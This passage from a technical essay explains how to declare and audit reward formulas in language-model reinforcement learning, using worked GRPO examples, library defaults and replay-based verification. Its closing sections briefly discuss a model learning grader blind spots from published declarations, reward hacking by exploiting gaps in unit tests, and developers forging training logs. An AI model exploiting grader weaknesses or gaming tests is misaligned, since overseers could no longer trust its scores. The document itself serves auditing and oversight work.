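| Small constants | ε and any floor, with their place in the formula | 1, 2, 3 |
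| Clipping | Limits, place in the formula, and fraction of scores beyond each limit | 1 |
| Filtering | Which groups or responses the code drops, and on which score it decides | 2 |
| Outside terms | β, KL estimator and placement, reference model, entropy bonus and other losses | 3 |
| Changes | Every schedule, controller, restart or manual adjustment | 4 |
| Code | Library, version, local changes and full configuration | All |
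| Effective weights | Weight per point, weight per standard deviation and contribution share, logged throughout the run | 4 |

The score a component gives an output with nothing to assess can substantially affect the total. Rangapur and colleagues tested their components on constructed answers and found that returning a fixed middle score in such cases gave an empty answer a quarter of the total. The components now return zero in these cases.

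TRL also allows a component to return no score for a response, which excludes the component for that response. Suppose a component applies to a tenth of the prompts, where its scores average 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the code standardizes this component over the batch, it divides the scores by 0.1 when it skips the other prompts and by 0.27 when it counts them as zeros.

A component can even have a declared weight and never apply. In Hugging Face's example of training on mathematics and programming together, the dataset labels programming problems "code", but the programming reward only scores problems labeled "coding", so it returns no score for any prompt. Its real weight would be zero, even though its declared weight would be 1.0. The share of groups in which the component varies would also be zero, so reporting that share would make the error visible.

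The order of filtering and normalization also changes the advantages. NeMo RL has an option, off by default, that excludes responses cut off at the length limit from the loss but keeps them in the baseline. If response 4 in the four-response example were cut off with this option on, response 1 would still have an advantage of −0.45. If the code instead removed response 4 before calculating the mean and standard deviation, response 1 would get −0.27.

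If a filter leaves only one response in a group, verl sets the mean to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, so the advantage equals the raw total. If only response 1 remained, its advantage would be +0.8. A filter can also act mainly on one component. For example, the DeepSeek-V3.2 filter removes only responses with negative advantages, so it could weaken a penalty more than a reward.

A library's default KL penalty settings can differ between algorithms. TRL's GRPO puts the penalty in the loss and sets β to 0, while its RLOO puts the penalty in the reward and sets β to 0.05. NVIDIA lists an option in NeMo RL that moves the penalty into the reward. TRL can also update the reference model during training. With that option on, TRL by default replaces the reference every 512 steps with a mixture of 60% current policy and 40% old reference.

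The objective can change during training even if the weights don't. TRL passes the state of the training run to each reward function, so a function can become stricter as training proceeds while its weight stays at 1.0. For a controller that chooses among predefined reward schedules, like the one in *Qwen-Planner-Agent*, a declaration should include the possible schedules, the controller's limits and a log of its choices.

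Developers may have to add some of the logging themselves. TRL records the mean and standard deviation of each component, but NeMo RL records only totals unless the developer adds code to log each component. Neither records the correlations between components, which developers need to calculate contribution shares when there are more than two components.

### What a declaration can omit

A developer can omit from the declaration details that multiply the whole update by the same number. If every group has the same size, these include the choice between n and n − 1 in the standard deviation and the factor G/(G − 1) from leaving a response out of its own baseline. Under ordinary GRPO, weights of 8 and 2 also have the same effect as 0.8 and 0.2 if ε is negligible.

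This holds only if the factor multiplies every term. In TRL's RLOO, the factor G/(G − 1) does, because the KL penalty is part of the reward. With GRPO and a KL penalty in the loss, the choice between n and n − 1 affects only the advantages, so the declaration has to state that choice.

### A filled-in example

Suppose a developer describes the objective of the four-response example like this: "We used GRPO with a normalized reward of 0.8 correctness and 0.2 style, and β = 0.04." Response 1, the plain correct answer, could then have any of these advantages:

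| Interpretation | Advantage of response 1 |
|---|---|
| Total-first, group mean and standard deviation | −0.45 |
| Total-first, group mean only | −0.20 |
| Total-first, mean and standard deviation of the two-prompt batch | +0.12 |
| Component-first, before any batch step | +0.53 |
| Style clipped at 1, then total-first | +0.70 |

The description doesn't even tell a reader whether training encourages or discourages a plain correct answer. An adequate declaration, using the earlier batch of two prompts as the first batch, could look like this:

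| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Components | Correctness is 0 or 1, from an answer-checking program. Style is 0 to 10, from version 3 of a reward model. Both cover every prompt and give an empty answer 0. |
| Raw scores, first batch | Correctness has a mean of 0.25, and standard deviations of 0.5 and 0 on the two prompts. Style has a mean of 2.75, and standard deviations of 2.24 and 0.5. The correlation on prompt 1 is −0.45. Correctness varies in half of the groups and style in all of them. |
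| Formula | Total = 0.8 × correctness + 0.2 × style. Advantage = (total − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε). The loss averages over all tokens in the batch. |
| Statistics | From the four current responses to each prompt, recalculated at every step, dividing by n |
| Small constants | ε = 0.000001; no floor |
| Clipping | None on scores, totals or advantages; probability ratios limited to 0.8 to 1.2 |
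| Filtering | None |
| Outside terms | KL penalty in the loss, k3 estimator, β = 0.04, fixed reference model; no entropy bonus or other losses |
| Changes | None |
| Code | Library and version, link to local changes, full configuration attached |
| Effective weights, first batch | Per point: correctness 1.79 and style 0.45 on prompt 1, style 2.00 on prompt 2. Per standard deviation: correctness 0.89 and style 1.00 on prompt 1, style 1.00 on prompt 2. Average contribution share: correctness 20%, style 80%. Later batches in the attached log. |
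| Worked example | Scores of (1, 0), (1, 4), (0, 2) and (0, 6) give advantages of −0.45, +1.34, −1.34 and +0.45. |

Readers can use the worked example to check their understanding of the formula. The form also shows that the declared 80 to 20 split is reversed in the first batch. A developer who wanted correctness to dominate could notice this before paying for the full run.

A reader can also calculate the KL penalty's coefficient in raw reward units as βσ, which is 0.018 for the first prompt and 0.004 for the second.

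### Trade secrets, gaming and length

Publishing reward weights may help competitors only a little, even when finding them took expensive experiments. Rangapur and colleagues tuned theirs by hand, and a competitor who knew them could skip some of that work. But Rangapur and colleagues attribute OCRia-1's performance mainly to its training data, and the weights may not transfer well. In the experiments of Li, Woo and colleagues, the same weights produced a capable model at one size and a nearly useless one at another. Rangapur and colleagues also don't cite secrecy as their reason for leaving the weights out, but say that the values differ between runs. A table with one column per run would solve that problem.

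A declaration could also help people exploit a reward's weaknesses. If it shows that the code clips a safety penalty at −1, an attacker learns that training did not distinguish severe violations from mild ones and may look for the severe ones. A later model might also read the declaration in its training data and learn what its graders overlook. However, even with a secret declaration, the model being trained can find a fault in the reward by trial and error during reinforcement learning. The order of operations and the source of the statistics probably give an attacker little help compared with the text of a grader's instructions or a list of phrases that trigger a penalty.

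The declaration need not be long. Rangapur and colleagues already publish tables of all their components, so the 34 component weights and 16 panel weights would add only 50 numbers per run. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives short lists of settings for reproducing particular papers, including a β of 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1. The raw scores would also take little space. One pass through OCRia-1's 11,234 training pages, with 12 responses per page and 34 components, would produce about 4.6 million scores, or 18 megabytes at four bytes each.

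A reasonable compromise is to publish the formula, the weights, the normalization, the KL settings and a summary of the effective weights, and to give the rest to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor would get the scorers, the graders' instructions, the trigger lists and the raw scores. The AI Act already has a similar arrangement. Providers give the Annex XI documentation to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request but don't have to publish it.

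If even the component weights are too sensitive to publish, a developer can publish contribution shares for broad categories such as correctness, style and safety. A category's share is the sum of its components' shares, so grouping them hides the individual components without distorting the total. But a category with a small share can still contain a large reward and a large penalty that nearly cancel, so the auditor needs the component figures. A low share for safety may also mean only that violations are rare, so the public summary should include the penalty per violation.

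## Checking a declaration against training records

An auditor with access to the raw scores can test a declaration in four ways. In order of increasing effort, the auditor can recompute the advantages, fit a regression to them, run constructed scores through the training code, or rerun part of the training.

### Recomputing the advantages

The auditor applies the declared formula to each response's logged component scores and compares the results with the logged advantages. The check requires neither a GPU nor access to the model. A laptop could process the 4.6 million scores from one pass through OCRia-1's training pages, so the auditor can check every step rather than just a sample.

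Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py*, the source code of TRL's GRPO trainer, collects the necessary data in one place: the text of each response, its score on every component and its advantage. If the declared formula is right, the two sets of advantages should differ only by rounding. Larger differences often follow a pattern that suggests the cause:

| Where the advantages disagree | Likely cause |
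|---|---|
| Everywhere, by the same factor | n or n − 1 in the standard deviation |
| Everywhere, by a factor that varies between groups | The code pools different scores |
| Only in groups with little spread | The constant ε or a floor |
| Only in groups with extreme scores | Undeclared clipping |
| The responses rank differently | The order of operations, or swapped weights |

TRL, for instance, divides by n − 1, so the advantages in the four-response example would be −0.39, +1.16, −1.16 and +0.39. They are 13% closer to zero than the values in the filled-in declaration, which divides by n.

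If a component returns no score for a response, TRL's total-first code counts the missing score as zero, while its component-first code counts it as equal to the group's average.

The log must also keep enough digits to recompute the advantages accurately. In the earlier group of four correct answers, the totals were 1.002, 1.004, 1.006 and 1.008. Rounding them to two decimals would change the recomputed advantages from −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34 to −1, −1, +1 and +1.

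Summary statistics can't replace the individual scores. For example, TRL calculates its logged total, `reward`, from the raw weighted scores under either order of operations, so you can't tell from it which order produced the advantages. Averages also hide brief changes. If a developer raised style's weight from 0.2 to 1.0 for 10 of 500 steps, the average weight over the run would be 0.216.

### Regression when the formula is in doubt

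If the recomputed advantages don't match, or the declaration gives no formula, the auditor can estimate the weights per point from the log by fitting a linear regression within each group, with the advantage as the outcome and the component scores as the predictors. The table shows the results for the four-response example under four formulas. The error is the gap between each response's real advantage and the regression's prediction.

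| Formula | Correctness | Style | Ratio | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total-first | 1.79 | 0.45 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Component-first, before any batch step | 1.60 | 0.09 | 17.9 | 0 |
| Style clipped at 1, then total-first | 2.10 | 0.07 | 30 | 0.14 |
| Total clipped at 1, then standardized | 1.63 | 0.41 | 4.0 | 0.41 |

A regression on total-first data gives the declared ratio of 4 to 1. Data with a clipped total give the same ratio, even though clipping removed the difference between the stylish correct answer and the stylish wrong one. The auditor therefore has to check the regression's errors as well as its coefficients. Scores may have been clipped even when the fit is very good. With clipped style scores, the regression explains 98% of the variance, but an unclipped formula would leave only rounding error.

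If the declared weights are also in doubt, one group isn't enough to identify the order of operations, because total-first code with weights of 0.947 and 0.053 would also give a ratio of 17.9. A second group can distinguish the two possibilities. For example, if its correctness scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0 and its style scores are 2, 3, 2 and 3, total-first code would again give a ratio of 17.9, while component-first code with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would give 4.6.

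Fitting one regression to several groups can give misleading weights. In the earlier batch of two prompts, style's real weight under GRPO is 0.45 on one prompt and 2.00 on the other. A single regression over both gives 0.54 for style and 1.97 for correctness, a correctness-to-style ratio of 3.7 to 1 that applies to neither prompt.

However, after subtracting the mean, a group of G responses can determine at most G − 1 coefficients, so OCRia-1's groups of 12 could not determine the weights of 34 components. The auditor would have to combine groups under an assumed formula. For example, the auditor can test for component-first code by standardizing each component within its group and checking whether the coefficients are equal in every group, as they should be before any batch step.

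Noise in the log, such as rounding, makes the estimated coefficients less certain when components are correlated. If two components have a correlation of 0.98, their coefficients are about five times as uncertain as they would be if the components were uncorrelated. Leaving out a component can also distort the coefficients of the others. In the four-response example, a regression on correctness alone gives correctness a weight of 0.89, half the real value, because the correct answers have worse style.

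### Running constructed scores through the code

With access to the training code, the auditor can choose scores that separate the possible formulas. Each test needs only a few numbers:

| Test | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Enter the worked example from the declaration | Whether the code and the declaration agree |
| Multiply all style scores by 10 | Component-first advantages stay almost the same; total-first advantages change |
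| Change one group's scores and watch another group | The other group changes if the code pools scores over the batch |
| Enter the same batch twice | The advantages change if the code uses running statistics |
| Raise one style score step by step | The advantages stop changing at a clipping limit |
| Make every answer correct, with tiny differences in style | The size of ε or a floor |
| Rename a component | Whether the code assigns weights by alphabetical order |

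Some frameworks make such tests easier. vLLM's documentation for the vime framework describes a mode that runs only the training half on fixed inputs and an option to save generated responses. slime, another open-source framework, includes automated tests that save a set of responses and then train on them.

These tests check only the code and configuration that the developer provides, which may differ from those used in the real run. A test on one machine can also miss statistics that each worker keeps separately. The auditor should therefore run some logged batches through the code as well and compare the advantages it computes with the logged ones.

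### Replaying updates: the Hugging Face reproduction

Even if every advantage is right, the KL penalty in the loss, PPO's ratio limit, the averaging over tokens or the optimizer may differ from the declaration. To check these, the auditor has to restore a checkpoint and repeat some updates. Reusing the recorded responses avoids generation, which is often the slowest part of training.

Huang, Liu and von Werra did this in *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, when they rebuilt OpenAI's 2019 TensorFlow RLHF code in PyTorch for Hugging Face. To find out why the two versions behaved differently, they recorded the prompts, responses and rewards from OpenAI's code and trained on them with different optimizers. The table shows the state after two passes over the data.

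| Measure | OpenAI's code | PyTorch's Adam | Adam rewritten to match TensorFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL divergence from the starting policy | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| Tokens beyond PPO's ratio limit | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
| Largest probability ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |

The cause was a small constant in Adam, the optimizer that turns gradients into parameter changes. The two libraries calculate the change to a parameter at step t as follows:

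TensorFlow: α · m · √(1 − β₂ᵗ) / (√v + ε)

PyTorch: α · m · √(1 − β₂ᵗ) / (√v + ε√(1 − β₂ᵗ))

Here α is the learning rate, m is a bias-corrected average of recent gradients, and v is an average of their squares. The decay rate β₂, usually 0.999, is unrelated to the KL coefficient. At the first step, the extra factor makes PyTorch's constant about 32 times smaller. If ε and a parameter's gradient are both 0.00001, PyTorch changes that parameter by half the learning rate, while TensorFlow changes it by about 1/33 of the learning rate.

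This affected the balance between reward and penalty, although neither formula had changed. The average log-ratio after the two passes was 1.7 times as large with PyTorch's Adam, so the next KL penalty would have been too. The problem was worse in GPT-2 XL, a larger model, where the KL divergence reached 17.5 in one run. Recomputing the advantages or fitting a regression would not have found the cause, because it was in the optimizer.

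The rewritten optimizer still did not match OpenAI's code exactly. About 14% more tokens went beyond the ratio limit, so another error with an effect of that size could have gone unnoticed.

The project also shows that a run can become hard to repeat within four years. By then, part of the original data from OpenAI's paper had been lost or corrupted. The old code ran only on a machine with eight 32 GB V100 GPUs, which the researchers could rent only from Amazon.

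### Why reruns differ

Two runs of the same code can differ even without tampering. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers affects the last digits, and GPUs often vary that order. Massoudi and colleagues fixed their random seeds but still expected gradients to vary by about 0.000001 between runs.

Reinforcement learning can magnify such differences. A tiny change in a probability can lead the model to sample a different word, which changes the rest of the response and its score. The new score changes the group's mean and standard deviation, which changes the advantages of the other responses.

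The generated text can vary even when the model does not change. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that an inference engine processes requests in batches, whose size affects the order of the additions. In one test, 50 trials with the same prompt produced up to 18 different outputs. A deterministic mode produced only one output but took 34% more time on average. With further changes to the training code, two GRPO runs on an 8-billion-parameter model had identical curves.

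*Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training* (Hu, Huang and colleagues) describes a similar mode for verl. The mode typically lowers training throughput by 10 to 30%, and by more if the reward comes from a neural reward model, which must then score responses one at a time. It doesn't work for agents that use tools over several turns, because tools take varying amounts of time to respond. Changing the number of GPUs that share a model can also change its output. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) addresses this problem with new low-level code.

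The developer has to turn these modes on before the original run, because an auditor can't make a finished run deterministic. Hu and colleagues recommend leaving theirs off in production, so exact reruns of production models will probably remain rare.

To recompute the KL penalty, an auditor needs to know which engine supplied the original log-probabilities. Most systems generate responses with one engine and calculate gradients with another, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, as *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. If the auditor's log-probabilities differ from the original ones by an average of 0.001 per token in the same direction, the log-ratio of a 1,000-token response changes by 1. With a β of 0.04, the penalty changes by 0.04.

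Engineers have removed this mismatch for some models. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes a run with a 1.7-billion-parameter model in which the two engines matched exactly. LMSYS's *Miles v0.1* (2026) also reports a difference of exactly zero in some configurations, but only for the Qwen 3 family.

### How much difference to allow

When exact agreement is impossible, the auditor has to choose a tolerance. *OVIG* (2026), a method for verifying training by replay, allows for small differences between honest parties because their hardware and software may differ. But Xia, Xu and Wang warn in *ReplayAudit* (2026) that a dishonest developer can exploit a tolerance by making many small changes that each stay within it.

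The tolerance should therefore depend on what the auditor compares. Raising the style weight from 0.20 to 0.21 in the four-response example would change response 1's advantage from −0.447 to −0.499. An auditor who recomputed the advantages would easily see this change, but the final models might score too similarly to reveal it. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), three nearly identical reinforcement-learning runs differed by about 1.6 points on one set of benchmarks and 2.0 on another, so a one-point difference after a full rerun would be weak evidence of a false declaration.

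Xia and colleagues don't need a tolerance for mismatches because they require deterministic training and the same type of hardware for the rerun. They reproduced 2,100 steps exactly on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Recording the run this way added 13 to 50% to the training time for the 7-billion-parameter model. Their experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they did not test response generation or reward calculations.

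Their checkpoints contain the model's weights, the optimizer's averages, the random-number state and the position in the data. A reinforcement-learning checkpoint would also need any running reward statistics, the current β and any adaptive multipliers.

Exact reruns on different hardware are possible but slow. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, pretrained a 1.6-billion-parameter model so that anyone can repeat any step on common processors or GPUs and get identical results. The run was pretraining, not reinforcement learning, and at full scale it was about five times slower than with optimized PyTorch.

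Because reruns take a lot of compute, an auditor will usually check only some steps. If a run has 200 steps and the auditor picks ten at random, the chance of picking an altered step is 5% if there is one and 23% if there are five. Xia and colleagues raised the chance of catching some violations by concentrating on steps with unusual losses or parameter changes. This cut the audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates, but raised it by 38% when the violation was skipped updates. A brief change to a reward weight might not cause unusual losses or parameter changes either, which is another reason to recompute the advantages for every step.

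### Incomplete logs, false logs and unsound scores

Logs often leave out most responses. By default, the detailed log in Thinking Machines' *RL Training Outputs* includes the content of only four groups. In a batch of 128 prompts, that would be about 3% of the groups, so an auditor could not rescore the other responses from that log.

A complete log may still be false. A developer could invent component scores that produce the logged advantages under the declared formula, and the log would pass both the recomputation and regression checks. The auditor can test for this by running the original scorers on a random sample of the logged responses. *SciCheck* (2026) looks for another kind of forgery, in which someone skips part of the training and fills the gap with copied records. It compares each record with the record from exactly one pass through the data earlier. An auditor could similarly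 search a reward log for repeated responses and scores.

Xia and colleagues require the developer to seal the records with cryptographic hashes before the auditor chooses which steps to check. This prevents later edits, but the original entries can still be false. In their test, the developer reported that one update had not changed the parameters. Rerunning that update produced a change of size 0.085, so the auditor rejected the record.

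Finally, the scores can be unsound even when the arithmetic is correct. If a program passes its unit tests by exploiting a gap in them, the log correctly shows a correctness score of 1, and the declared formula turns it into the expected advantage. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how to use a stronger but more resource-intensive check on some responses during training. Among methods allowed the same amount of this checking, final accuracy differed by 6 to 12 percentage points, depending on which responses the method checked and how it corrected their rewards. When a run uses such checks, its log should include the original score, the result of the stronger check and the corrected reward.
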